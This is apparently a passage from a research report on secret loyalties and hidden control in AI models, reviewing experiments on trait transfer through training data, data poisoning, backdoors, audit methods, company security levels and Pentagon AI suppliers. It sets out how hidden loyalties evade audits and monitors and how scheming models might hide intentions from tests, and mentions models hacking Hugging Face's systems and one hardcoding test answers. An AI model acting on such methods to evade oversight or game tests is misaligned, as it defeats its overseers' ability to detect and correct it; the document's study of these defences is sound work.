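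Later preference training did not remove the inherited behaviour either. Tang and Yen gave two students the same kind of DPO that companies use to make models safer, and both became more cautious. The students of the harm-accepting teacher were 15 and 17 points less cautious than students of the unaltered model before this training, and still 13 and 7 points less cautious afterwards. A single round of DPO is weak protection for a developer that does not know what it is trying to correct.

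In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate contamination of training data, citing secret loyalties as their reason for the study. A favourable attitude towards a politician, a religion or a country passed between model families in nearly every combination they tried. None of eleven methods of cleaning the data reliably stopped it, including a filter that used exact knowledge of how the contamination worked. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. After training, one Qwen model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers but Catholicism in only 12%, while the figures for one of Google's Gemma models were 6% and 38%.

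Draganov and colleagues found that the effect depended on the share of affected examples in the training data, not their absolute number, which gives the doubters some support. This differs from the experiment where 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor. Text by the old model might make up a large share of a successor's fine-tuning data but only a small share of its pre-training data. The experiments reviewed here all taught students whose pre-training had already begun or finished, so they do not show how much a new model would inherit if the old model's text were only a small part of all its training data.

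These experiments also leave out the case closest to latent control, a dormant backdoor. Each teacher either had instructions to favour something while it wrote or had been trained to have a general preference or attitude. A dormant backdoor does nothing while a model writes training data, so the text might be no different from a clean model's. If the two models share a base, the theory suggests that something might pass on anyway, because the student's weights move towards the teacher's whatever the text is about. If the successor has a new base, it may inherit nothing. A new base doesn't guarantee this, because researchers have built backdoors specifically to survive distillation. But an ordinary dormant backdoor is probably less likely to reach a successor through text the old model writes than a broad loyalty that affects all of that text.

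### Why some behaviours are harder to change than others

The evidence on reversing inherited traits is more encouraging when the trait is obvious. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) passed broad misalignment from a teacher to student models built on the same base model. They did this by three methods, including one in which the teacher only scored words the student had written. Training the students on aligned data from almost any single subject, or having them learn from an aligned teacher, largely restored good behaviour. A developer would not need to know where the misalignment came from, because ordinary examples of good behaviour directly counter it. Such training would have nothing to correct in a model that behaves well until a hidden loyalty is activated.

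Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* draws a similar line. It concerns the behaviour that companies choose openly and set out in written standards, and asks why today's choices might persist in much more capable models. It identifies four kinds of inertia:

- Direct inertia comes from old models' answers and reasoning, which companies reuse as training data, and from what people write about AI systems online.
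- Institutional inertia arises inside the company. Staff have negotiated the existing standard, built training methods around it and tested it in billions of conversations, so a large change is expensive and risky.
- User-and-developer inertia comes from customers who dislike change and from software that assumes a model will keep behaving as it does.
- Norm-setting inertia comes from public expectations. If people know that models are impartial, a company that openly made one partial would face protest.

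Forethought expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be easy to change, because a company can write training examples against them. It thinks abstract attitudes and goals could be much harder to change quickly from one generation to the next, though it finds the strength of direct inertia difficult to judge. The *Imprinting* results give this view some support, since preference training narrowed an inherited attitude without erasing it.

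Only some of these forces help preserve hidden behaviour. Customers cannot grow attached to a loyalty they have never seen, and public expectations of impartiality work against the principal if the loyalty is exposed. What people write about a model online is unlikely to pass on a loyalty that nobody knows about. The experiments show that text reused from the old model can pass it on. Institutional habit may also pass it on, because a company that reuses a trusted dataset or scoring method also reuses whatever somebody has hidden in it. Forethought thinks this habit would be particularly important if the intelligence of AI systems were doubling every week for two or three months, since supervisors under pressure might well match each model to the last one by default.

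*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a harmless habit that grew across the company's models. Starting with GPT-5.1, they mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. A scoring signal for one optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, but the habit spread beyond it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI explained that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when a company reuses the model's outputs as training data.

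OpenAI fixed the problem by retiring the personality, removing the signal and filtering the data, much as Forethought would predict for a narrow and visible behaviour. But GPT-5.5 still had the habit, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. The habit had therefore lasted through several versions of the product, even though every user could see it and nobody was trying to hide it. The case is not clean evidence of inheritance, since the same faulty signal may have produced the habit separately in more than one model. It does show that a fault in the training process can persist beyond the model in which it first appears.

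### How far AI systems now build their successors

Writers on power grabs rely on the third route when they argue that loyal systems would build loyal successors. This route depends on how much of that work AI systems do and how closely people watch it. The most detailed public measure is Anthropic's.

The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 an AI system "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26% of Anthropic's AI research that Claude led in August 2026 was at AL4, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Nothing that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system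 at that level would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it into use without a person.

The estimate that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development comes from the company itself, and Claude helped to produce it. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Using Claude to assess its own work might bias the result in either direction even if the model is honest. If the model were secretly loyal, it would be measuring its own influence. The 26% also covers many kinds of work, some of which would give an AI system no influence over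 what its successor learns.

OpenAI's claim is less precise. In *Research acceleration*, a post from early September, the company announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI disclosed in the same post that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's September figures appear to be the latest from either company as of early October 2026.

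People therefore still choose the research priorities, give the instructions and supervise the results, but they can do all of this without reading what the AI systems produce. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, but people read only a tiny share of the transcripts. The monitor looks for dangerous operations, so it might miss a slightly altered selection of training examples. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees', which would let people other than its managers see this work.

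No experiment described here tests whether a secretly loyal AI system could covertly make its successor loyal. *Imprinting* provides the closest evidence. It found that the choice of teacher changed the students' attitudes even though every answer was correct and harmless, but the researchers chose the teacher. If an AI system made that choice, reviewing the training data for errors or harmful content would not reveal what the successor had inherited, so the developer would need a record of which model wrote the data and who approved its use.

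## Experiments on whether audits find hidden behaviour

In the worked example of survival, each audit had a one-in-ten chance of finding hidden behaviour. Researchers can measure this chance instead of guessing it, by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who do not know what it is to find it. In the experiments so far, success has ranged from never to nearly always, depending mostly on what the auditors could see and how much they already suspected.

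Ordinary benchmarks, which score a model on a fixed set of questions, are the weakest check. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) examined AI agents with a backdoor that sent the user's credentials to an outsider once the system date reached a chosen year. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter versions scored within a point of the original model, and alignment tests did not distinguish them from clean models either. At standard settings, none of the compromised agents' replies mentioned sending the credentials, although the original model, shown the same action in its history, mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies.

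### Questioning the model

Lamerton and Roger asked more pointed questions. They audited models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters that had a narrow loyalty to a particular politician, along with a second 7-billion-parameter version, and used five techniques that need only inputs and outputs:

- In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it secretly serves.
- In an assistant prefill, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model finish it.
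- A scratchpad prefill does the same with private notes in which the model appears to plan its answer.
- In base-model generation, the auditor drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text about its loyalty.
- With model-completed user turns, the model writes both sides of the conversation and so ends up questioning itself.

Lamerton and Roger ran each technique 30 times per model, at several levels of prior knowledge. They also ran 20 audits per model at each level with Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic. In Petri, an AI agent invents scenarios and talks to the model, and an AI judge then scores the conversation.

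| Level | What the auditors knew | Success of the five techniques | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No reliable difference from clean models |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | No reliable difference |
| 3 | The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | No reliable difference |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on technique and model | Little difference |
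| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | Not treated as an audit | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of audits, but also in 70% for one clean model |

At the first three levels, the four models gave 1,800 answers to the five techniques, and no answer revealed the loyalty. Knowing the principal's name helped, but knowing the activating condition did not.

The 17% is the success rate of a single attempt (5 of 30 interrogations of the 7-billion-parameter model), and attempts are easy to repeat. If they were independent, 30 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of finding the loyalty at least once. Lamerton and Roger checked every apparent success by hand and found no genuine ones in the clean models, so even one success would be meaningful. An auditor with the right name could therefore have caught this model quite reliably. But in three further versions of the same model, the five techniques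 succeeded only twice in 450 attempts at level 4.

Petri struggled partly because the clean models also sometimes gave harmful answers under pressure, and the judge scored them about as worrying as the compromised ones. In an earlier write-up with smaller samples, Lamerton and Roger reported that the loyal models usually looked more benign than their clean counterparts, so ranking models by suspicion would have tended to put the clean ones at the top. Even at level 5, the smallest clean model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits, compared with only 40% for its compromised counterpart.

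Audits worked better when they checked a specific suspicion. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the real principal, who stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The five questioning techniques drew loyal behaviour 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for the others. This suggests that auditors could test every pairing of a plausible principal with a plausible condition. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive, but the cost looks manageable if the list of plausible principals is as short as Banerjee thinks. Testing 25 names with 100 conditions, at 20 conversations per pairing, would take 50,000 conversations, which a large developer could afford. It would be harder to write the 100 conditions so that one of them matched the attacker's.

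These loyalties were narrow and did not always appear when they should have. The loyal behaviour appeared about 70% of the time in suitable conversations similar to those used in training, but only 40% to 50% of the time in Petri's level 5 audits of the three main models. A principal could not fully rely on a loyalty that auditors struggle to trigger. Lamerton and Roger expect that a better-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable, but nobody has yet tested whether that would also make it easier to find.

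### An AI investigator with better tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools on a wider range of behaviours. They gave each of 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about what was hidden. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

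| What the investigator could use | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% |
| Petri's results | Summaries and transcripts from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Assisted text completion | A second AI model writes many openings, which the audited model continues as raw text | 58.0% |
| Assisted user turns | The audited model writes what a user might say in many different conversations | 53.2% |
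| Assisted prefilling | The audited model finishes answers that the second AI model has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | The tool pushes the model's internal activity towards a pattern found in honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best methods did better than chat only when a second AI model supplied the investigator's openings. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without this help, the investigator never used the tool.

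White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often name, such as "criticism of government". Another used an activation oracle, a separate model that describes the activity in words. On the models easiest to audit, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the other models, they made no difference or lowered it. Anthropic says in its summary of the benchmark that these tools help mainly on easier targets.

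Audit success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the model to deny it. Averaged over all the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none did more than 2.1 percentage points better. Nobody knows which group a real attacker's model would resemble.

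The investigator also failed to use evidence it already had. One model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into the code. A white-box tool showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become less common as agents improve.

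Even the chat-only rate of 35.5% is far above the one in ten used in the worked example. But the benchmark favours auditors. Every model in it has something to find, so the figures do not include false accusations of clean models. Allowing ten guesses also leaves a lot of room for luck. More importantly, many of the successes come from behaviours that show in everyday answers. The chat-only investigator found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it would have much less to notice if the model had a dormant loyalty.

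### Looking inside the model

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind auditing game in which one group trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its trainers scored it. Four other teams with different degrees of access tried to identify the objective, and three succeeded. According to Lamerton and Roger, sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, while direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions. In a similar game run by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who saw only outputs could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

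Such games are hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer cannot play again. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 95%. Still, the game shows that people can find a hidden objective without being told what it is, which one might doubt given the long record of failed black-box audits.

Probes are a less resource-intensive way to use a model's internals. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal activity, such as whether the model is about to misbehave. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes to detect when the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to act on their triggers. The result was encouraging, but a probe reads the activity that a particular input produces, so it may detect nothing until somebody supplies the trigger.

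Later comparisons of probes with black-box monitors have had mixed results. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists studies in which probes did as well or better, for instance at spotting models that lie in response to unsafe requests. It also cites a test in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. According to the paper, its own more elaborate probes are highly effective at detecting sabotage and unspoken deception.

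Developers can compare a model with its own earlier version, which outside auditors usually cannot do. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fed the same text to a small model before and after fine-tuning had given it a backdoor, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences in internal activity. One of the resulting features responded only when the trigger was present. It caught 25% of the inputs that contained the trigger, which was the highest score possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of inputs (125 of 2,500) and 500 inputs contained the trigger.

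Kumar's method would be hard to use in an audit because it relied on knowing the trigger. He had inputs that contained the trigger and chose the feature that best matched them. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would face thousands of features with no obvious way to tell which mattered. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 360 million parameters.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for a backdoor's trigger without knowing it in advance or assuming that a backdoor exists. The method reads the stored weights of a fine-tuned model without running it and ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to be part of a trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. But the method looks for particular words, and a loyalty that responds to a situation,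 or that is always active, may have no such word.

Pallakonda and colleagues found two more methods that worked on their agents. One increases the randomness in the model's choice of words, which can make a planted action appear without its trigger. At one setting, a compromised model took the malicious action in about 1.3% of ordinary requests. The auditor needs the weights and some way to recognise the action as malicious. The other method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way, so it is practical for the developer or a company that distributes models, but not for most customers.

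### Reading the training data

Auditors with access to the training data can look for the examples that taught the model its hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger tried this by mixing poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how worrying each one was from 1 to 5.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Conversations rated 5 | Of which poisoned | Precision |
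|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The monitor flagged at least one poisoned conversation in every sample, succeeding where the questioning techniques had failed. It also wrongly gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Its precision fell as the poison grew rarer because the number of false alarms stayed the same while there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. It caught roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations, judging by the number expected in each sample.

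If these rates held when one conversation in 100,000 was poisoned, the monitor would flag about 5,000 harmless conversations for each poisoned one. Lamerton and Roger are more optimistic, because one clear example can be enough to start an investigation. In their data, the model gave practical advice on political violence, which a human reviewer would recognise at once. Poisoned data can be less obvious, though. In the experiments where lists of numbers passed on a fondness for owls, the lists contained nothing that a monitor for worrying content would flag.

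Filtering a whole pre-training set is harder still. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each are enough to plant a backdoor, an attacker would need to put 287 million poisoned tokens into the data, or 0.00029% of the total, for enough of them to get past the filter. The calculation assumes that the filter never removes good text by mistake and that 250 documents would still be enough for a model several hundred times larger than the models on which researchers measured that figure. Even so, it shows why a filter that catches nearly all poisoned text may not be good enough.

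Records of the data can help after filtering has failed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record the source and date of every document and, for AI-written text, which model produced it. If someone later discovers a hidden behaviour, investigators can trace where it probably came from and which other models learned from the same material. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples to test whether the filters still catch them, since an insider might have tampered with the filters.

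### Three levels of company security

An audit can expose a plot only if the company uses the model that the auditors examined. Tom Davidson makes this a central point of his January 2026 Forethought note on data poisoning, where he distinguishes three levels of security, called Plans A, B and C.

Under Plan C, the lowest, the company audits its models but cannot reliably stop someone from replacing a widely used model with one that has different weights or standing instructions. Davidson suspects that the leading companies are now in this position. If he is right, the argument that audits would expose hidden control is weak however good the audits become, because an insider could put a secretly loyal model into service that no auditor had ever seen. The insider would also have little reason to hide anything for years, since he could make the switch shortly before he needed it. Davidson regards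 this as an information security problem that auditing research cannot solve.

Under Plan B, the company also prevents such replacements. The experiments on questioning models and looking inside them apply most directly here, because the auditors have the right model but no trustworthy record of its training data. Davidson thinks the attacker is in a much stronger position than under Plan A and expects Plan B to be insufficient in the end. He thinks secret loyalties that depend on a password are very hard for audits to catch, and Lamerton and Roger's results at the first three levels of knowledge are consistent with that.

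Plan A adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data. The company can filter the data before training and search it again afterwards if an audit raises suspicion. Davidson believes defenders would then have a strong advantage. The argument that hidden control would be exposed before it is used is most convincing under this plan, though the evidence that data searches work still comes mostly from blatant examples.

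Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, since very capable AI could speed up the necessary engineering. But he expects Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years. Rapid progress would therefore weaken the case that hidden control would decay or be exposed, because the control would have to last for less time and companies would have weaker defences when it was used. The forecast is also for companies in general, whereas a chief executive who is himself the principal has a motive to keep his own company at Plan C.

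Banerjee and Aarne describe some measures that would move a company up these levels. It could require several people to approve each release. It could also regularly compare a hash (a short fingerprint of a file) of the model in service with the hash of the approved version. This comparison is harder during training, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, similarly concludes that robust security needs defences at every stage of the AI supply chain. The programme began by trying to detect compromised models and later put more effort into repairing them.

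### Whether more audits bring more exposure

The argument that audits would expose a hidden behaviour assumes that each audit brings a new chance of finding it. Lamerton and Roger's 1,800 unsuccessful attempts are evidence against this when auditors have only outputs and no name, since repeating those techniques would probably have found nothing more. Repetition is more useful if a method has some chance of success. In 1 run of 16, the chat-only investigator discovered that one AuditBench model was quietly sceptical of AI regulation. At that rate, 16 independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one success, but they would also produce 160 guesses, nearly all wrong, that someone would have to check.

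Changing the method helped far more. The investigator identified the same model in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, and in 15 with assisted prefilling. A tool that is worse on average can still help if it finds different behaviours. The investigator found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 of 64 with Petri's results, although Petri was slightly worse overall. If the runs were independent, one run of each kind would find that behaviour about 74% of the time, compared with 46% for two chat-only runs. The number of different methods therefore matters more than the number of audits, and methods that miss the same behaviours add little to each other.

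Developers can also try new methods on stored copies of old models, so the risk of exposure would rise in jumps rather than steadily. Attackers can adapt to a technique once it is public. When Khilar tested eight backdoors adapted to escape the method, its usual rule no longer identified the trigger, though traces remained in the weights. A backdoor planted before the method existed would have no such protection, which is the best argument that a long wait favours the auditors.

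Audits can depend on which records and model versions the developer kept. Khilar's method needs no training data, but Kumar's requires the version of the model from before fine-tuning. The weight comparison that Pallakonda and colleagues used depends on knowing how the developer trained the suspect model, and auditors can't search training data that nobody saved. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers keep cryptographically signed records of each saved version, with its data sources, training settings and test results. A signature would make it harder for an insider to swap the stored copy for a clean one. However, saving everything at every step of training would take an enormous amount of storage, and an executive who controlled the archive could order its deletion. Copies held by an outside body would be safer from such an order.

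Finding a loyalty in an old model could also help auditors examine the one in use, because it might give them the principal's name. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, knowing the name made questioning begin to work.

Some models may recognise that they are being tested. Banerjee and Aarne warn that an AI system capable of scheming could hide its intentions from evaluators and pursue the attacker's aims only in real use. A broad loyalty would need this ability to stay hidden, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger, so it would become harder to find as models got better at telling tests from real work. Every black-box audit could then fail because the model recognised the test.

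In a mild version of the problem, one AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The chat-only investigator rarely noticed, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model often invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for another. This worked because it drew out what the model had learned about its users and did not rely on how the model behaved towards a suspected auditor.

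Auditors can also watch what a model does in real use, where any behaviour it holds back during tests would have to appear. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes before it runs. A small classifier screens every action, and when it marks one as critical, a larger model reads the surrounding conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the action. In a test on about 10,000 actions, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. All the malicious actions were the same theft of credentials, so the test is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other kinds of harm. An order to move troops might look entirely justified if it came from someone with the authority to give it.

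A monitor of this kind detects nothing while a loyalty is dormant, so it cannot expose a plot before the loyalty activates. It might then stop the first harmful action, provided the principal could not switch off the monitor or replace the model that does the judging.

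## How often AI models are replaced, who depends on them and who may inspect them

The worked example of survival assumed that a developer trains its model further every two months. Release dates suggest that two of the largest companies train at close to this pace. Epoch AI lists the dates alongside its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model.

| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | Days since the last | GPT (OpenAI) | Days since the last |
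|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | |
| Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | 75 | GPT-5.1, 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 111 | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 73 | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 70 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 | | |

The average gap between versions is 74 days for Opus and 65 days for GPT. At this pace, a principal who waited two years would see about ten new versions of Opus or eleven of GPT. The table leaves out smaller models and versions made for coding.

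Companies withdraw models much more slowly than they release them. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and withdrew it a year later. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, stayed in service until January 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT only in February 2026. Forethought says OpenAI found GPT-4o hard to drop because users disliked losing its familiar manner. Several versions are therefore in service at any time, and a hidden behaviour could remain in an older one for a year after the developer had unknowingly trained it out of the newest.

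The most capable model also changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

These figures are for models, but a principal cares about companies. Going by Epoch AI's scores, the lead appears to have passed from one OpenAI model to another three times between December 2025 and April 2026, from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.3 Codex, then to GPT-5.4 Pro, then to GPT-5.5 Pro. An executive at OpenAI would have worked for the leading company throughout those months, even though no single model led for long. The lead was narrow, however. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0 against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and each score has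 a margin of error of several points. So far, rivals have stayed about as close as the argument from competition requires.

### New versions built on an old base

Some new versions are built on an old base and so start out with anything planted in it. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights and describes its training, so its models can be traced. It used the base it had pre-trained for V3 in 2024 to make R1, the May 2025 update of R1, and then, with some additional pre-training, V3.1 and V3.2. It moved to a new base only with V4 in April 2026, so a customer who installed every upgrade would have used models built on one base for sixteen months. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are consistent with this history: 4.0 × 10^24 operations for the updated R1, 4.2 × 10^24 for V3.2 and 9.7 × 10^24 for the largest V4 model.

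A hidden behaviour may not survive in a base model that stays in use, because developers can train the base much further. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, made Kimi K2.5 by continuing to pre-train the base of Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens, and Epoch AI's compute estimate is 38% higher for K2.5 than for K2. The additional training used about four thousand times as many tokens as the experiment in which a backdoor slowly faded from Pythia, which used about 3.6 billion, though Kimi K2 is a much larger model. If fading continues at anything like the logarithmic rate seen in Pythia, this much training might weaken a simple backdoor considerably, but nobody has measured this.

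It is much harder to tell how often the American companies change base models. Of the eleven models in the release table, Epoch AI gives a compute estimate only for GPT-5, and marks it as speculative. Short gaps between releases are weak evidence about how either model was made. Gaps of 28 or 42 days look too short to pre-train a frontier model from scratch, which suggests that the later version is further training of the earlier one, but companies can run several projects at once. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the ten or eleven releases in a two-year wait would be further training and how many would use a new base, the case in which hidden control is most likely to decay.

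### Versions that stay fixed

Some customers don't receive the new versions. Many of the model identifiers in Epoch AI's list contain a date, because developers sell fixed snapshots so that customers' software doesn't suddenly behave differently. A customer can stay on a snapshot until the developer retires it. A customer who holds the weights, as with an open model or one installed on a closed network, can keep using the same version for as long as they like. A model inside a vehicle or weapon that never connects to its maker can also stay in use unchanged.

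Freezing a model stops hidden control from decaying. In the worked example, removing the twelve rounds of training raises the chance that hidden control lasts two years unnoticed from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 4. Careful customers, such as armed forces and hospitals, have good reasons to freeze a version they have tested, so a hidden behaviour may last longest in the most sensitive systems.

A frozen model also has disadvantages for the principal. He cannot renew the behaviour or adapt it to new circumstances. Because the weights do not change, auditors can compare the model's hash with that of the approved version at any time and try new methods on the exact weights in use.

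There is little public evidence about how long such versions stay fixed. The best is from a lawsuit over Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic made for government work. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, or updates to them, to the Defense Department. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was deployed. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. So Anthropic apparently could not alter the installed model at will, but how often the department accepted updates is not public.

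### How many suppliers the Pentagon has

Until early 2026, the US Defense Department had a single source of advanced AI for its classified work. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology official, has since called this a mistake. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and reports his view that it would have been in trouble if that model had fallen behind.

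The War Department now has many more suppliers on paper. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announces deals with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. One stated aim is to avoid dependence on a single vendor. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), which lists seven of the eight, reports that the agreements cover two grades of network, the lower of which handles information classified up to secret.

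Eight suppliers will probably provide fewer than eight independent models. Oracle mainly rents out computing, and Microsoft and Amazon host other companies' models as well as training their own. If a department bought OpenAI's model both directly and through a cloud provider, any hidden control in that model could affect what it received under both contracts.

Having several models also does little to reveal a hidden loyalty if each does different work. Michael told reporters that users of the Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for intelligence data, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He concluded that each model suits different missions. This is a sensible way to use them, but if only one model does a job, nobody compares its answers with another's. Maven also has a single operator, the company Palantir, whichever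 model runs inside it, so a hidden rule in the platform's stored instructions could outlast every change of model.

It is harder to judge how much the military depends on AI than to count its contracts. The War Department says that 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, in its first five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there. But an official who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September complained that he could not build agents on the platform or connect it to his inbox. If most people still use GenAI.mil only to ask questions, a secret loyalty in it could slant advice but not move forces. Maven's intelligence work is closer to the kind of control that writers on power grabs have in mind.

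Other governments may have fewer suppliers to choose from. France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral in January 2026, and a country that insists on a domestic supplier may find only one company able to do the work. Relying on that company protects the country from a hidden loyalty planted in a model abroad but leaves it more exposed to one planted at home.

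### How long the Pentagon took to change supplier

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a large customer replacing a model it relied on. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. He gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The dispute was over restrictions Anthropic had stated openly, and nobody accused it of planting hidden behaviour.

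The Pentagon had no ready substitute for Anthropic's models at first. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that xAI had just agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems, but that sources doubted it would be a like-for-like replacement, and that ChatGPT and Gemini were available only in unclassified systems. Digital Watch's *Anthropic dispute pushes Pentagon toward new AI providers* reported that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the move could take more than a month. On 10 September, 195 days after the order, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had been moved.

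The department confirmed on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprinted BBC report, says Claude was still in use the week before, including in military operations against Iran. Its sources said Claude remained part of Maven, whereas Michael had said in September that the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success, so the exact date of the Maven move is uncertain.

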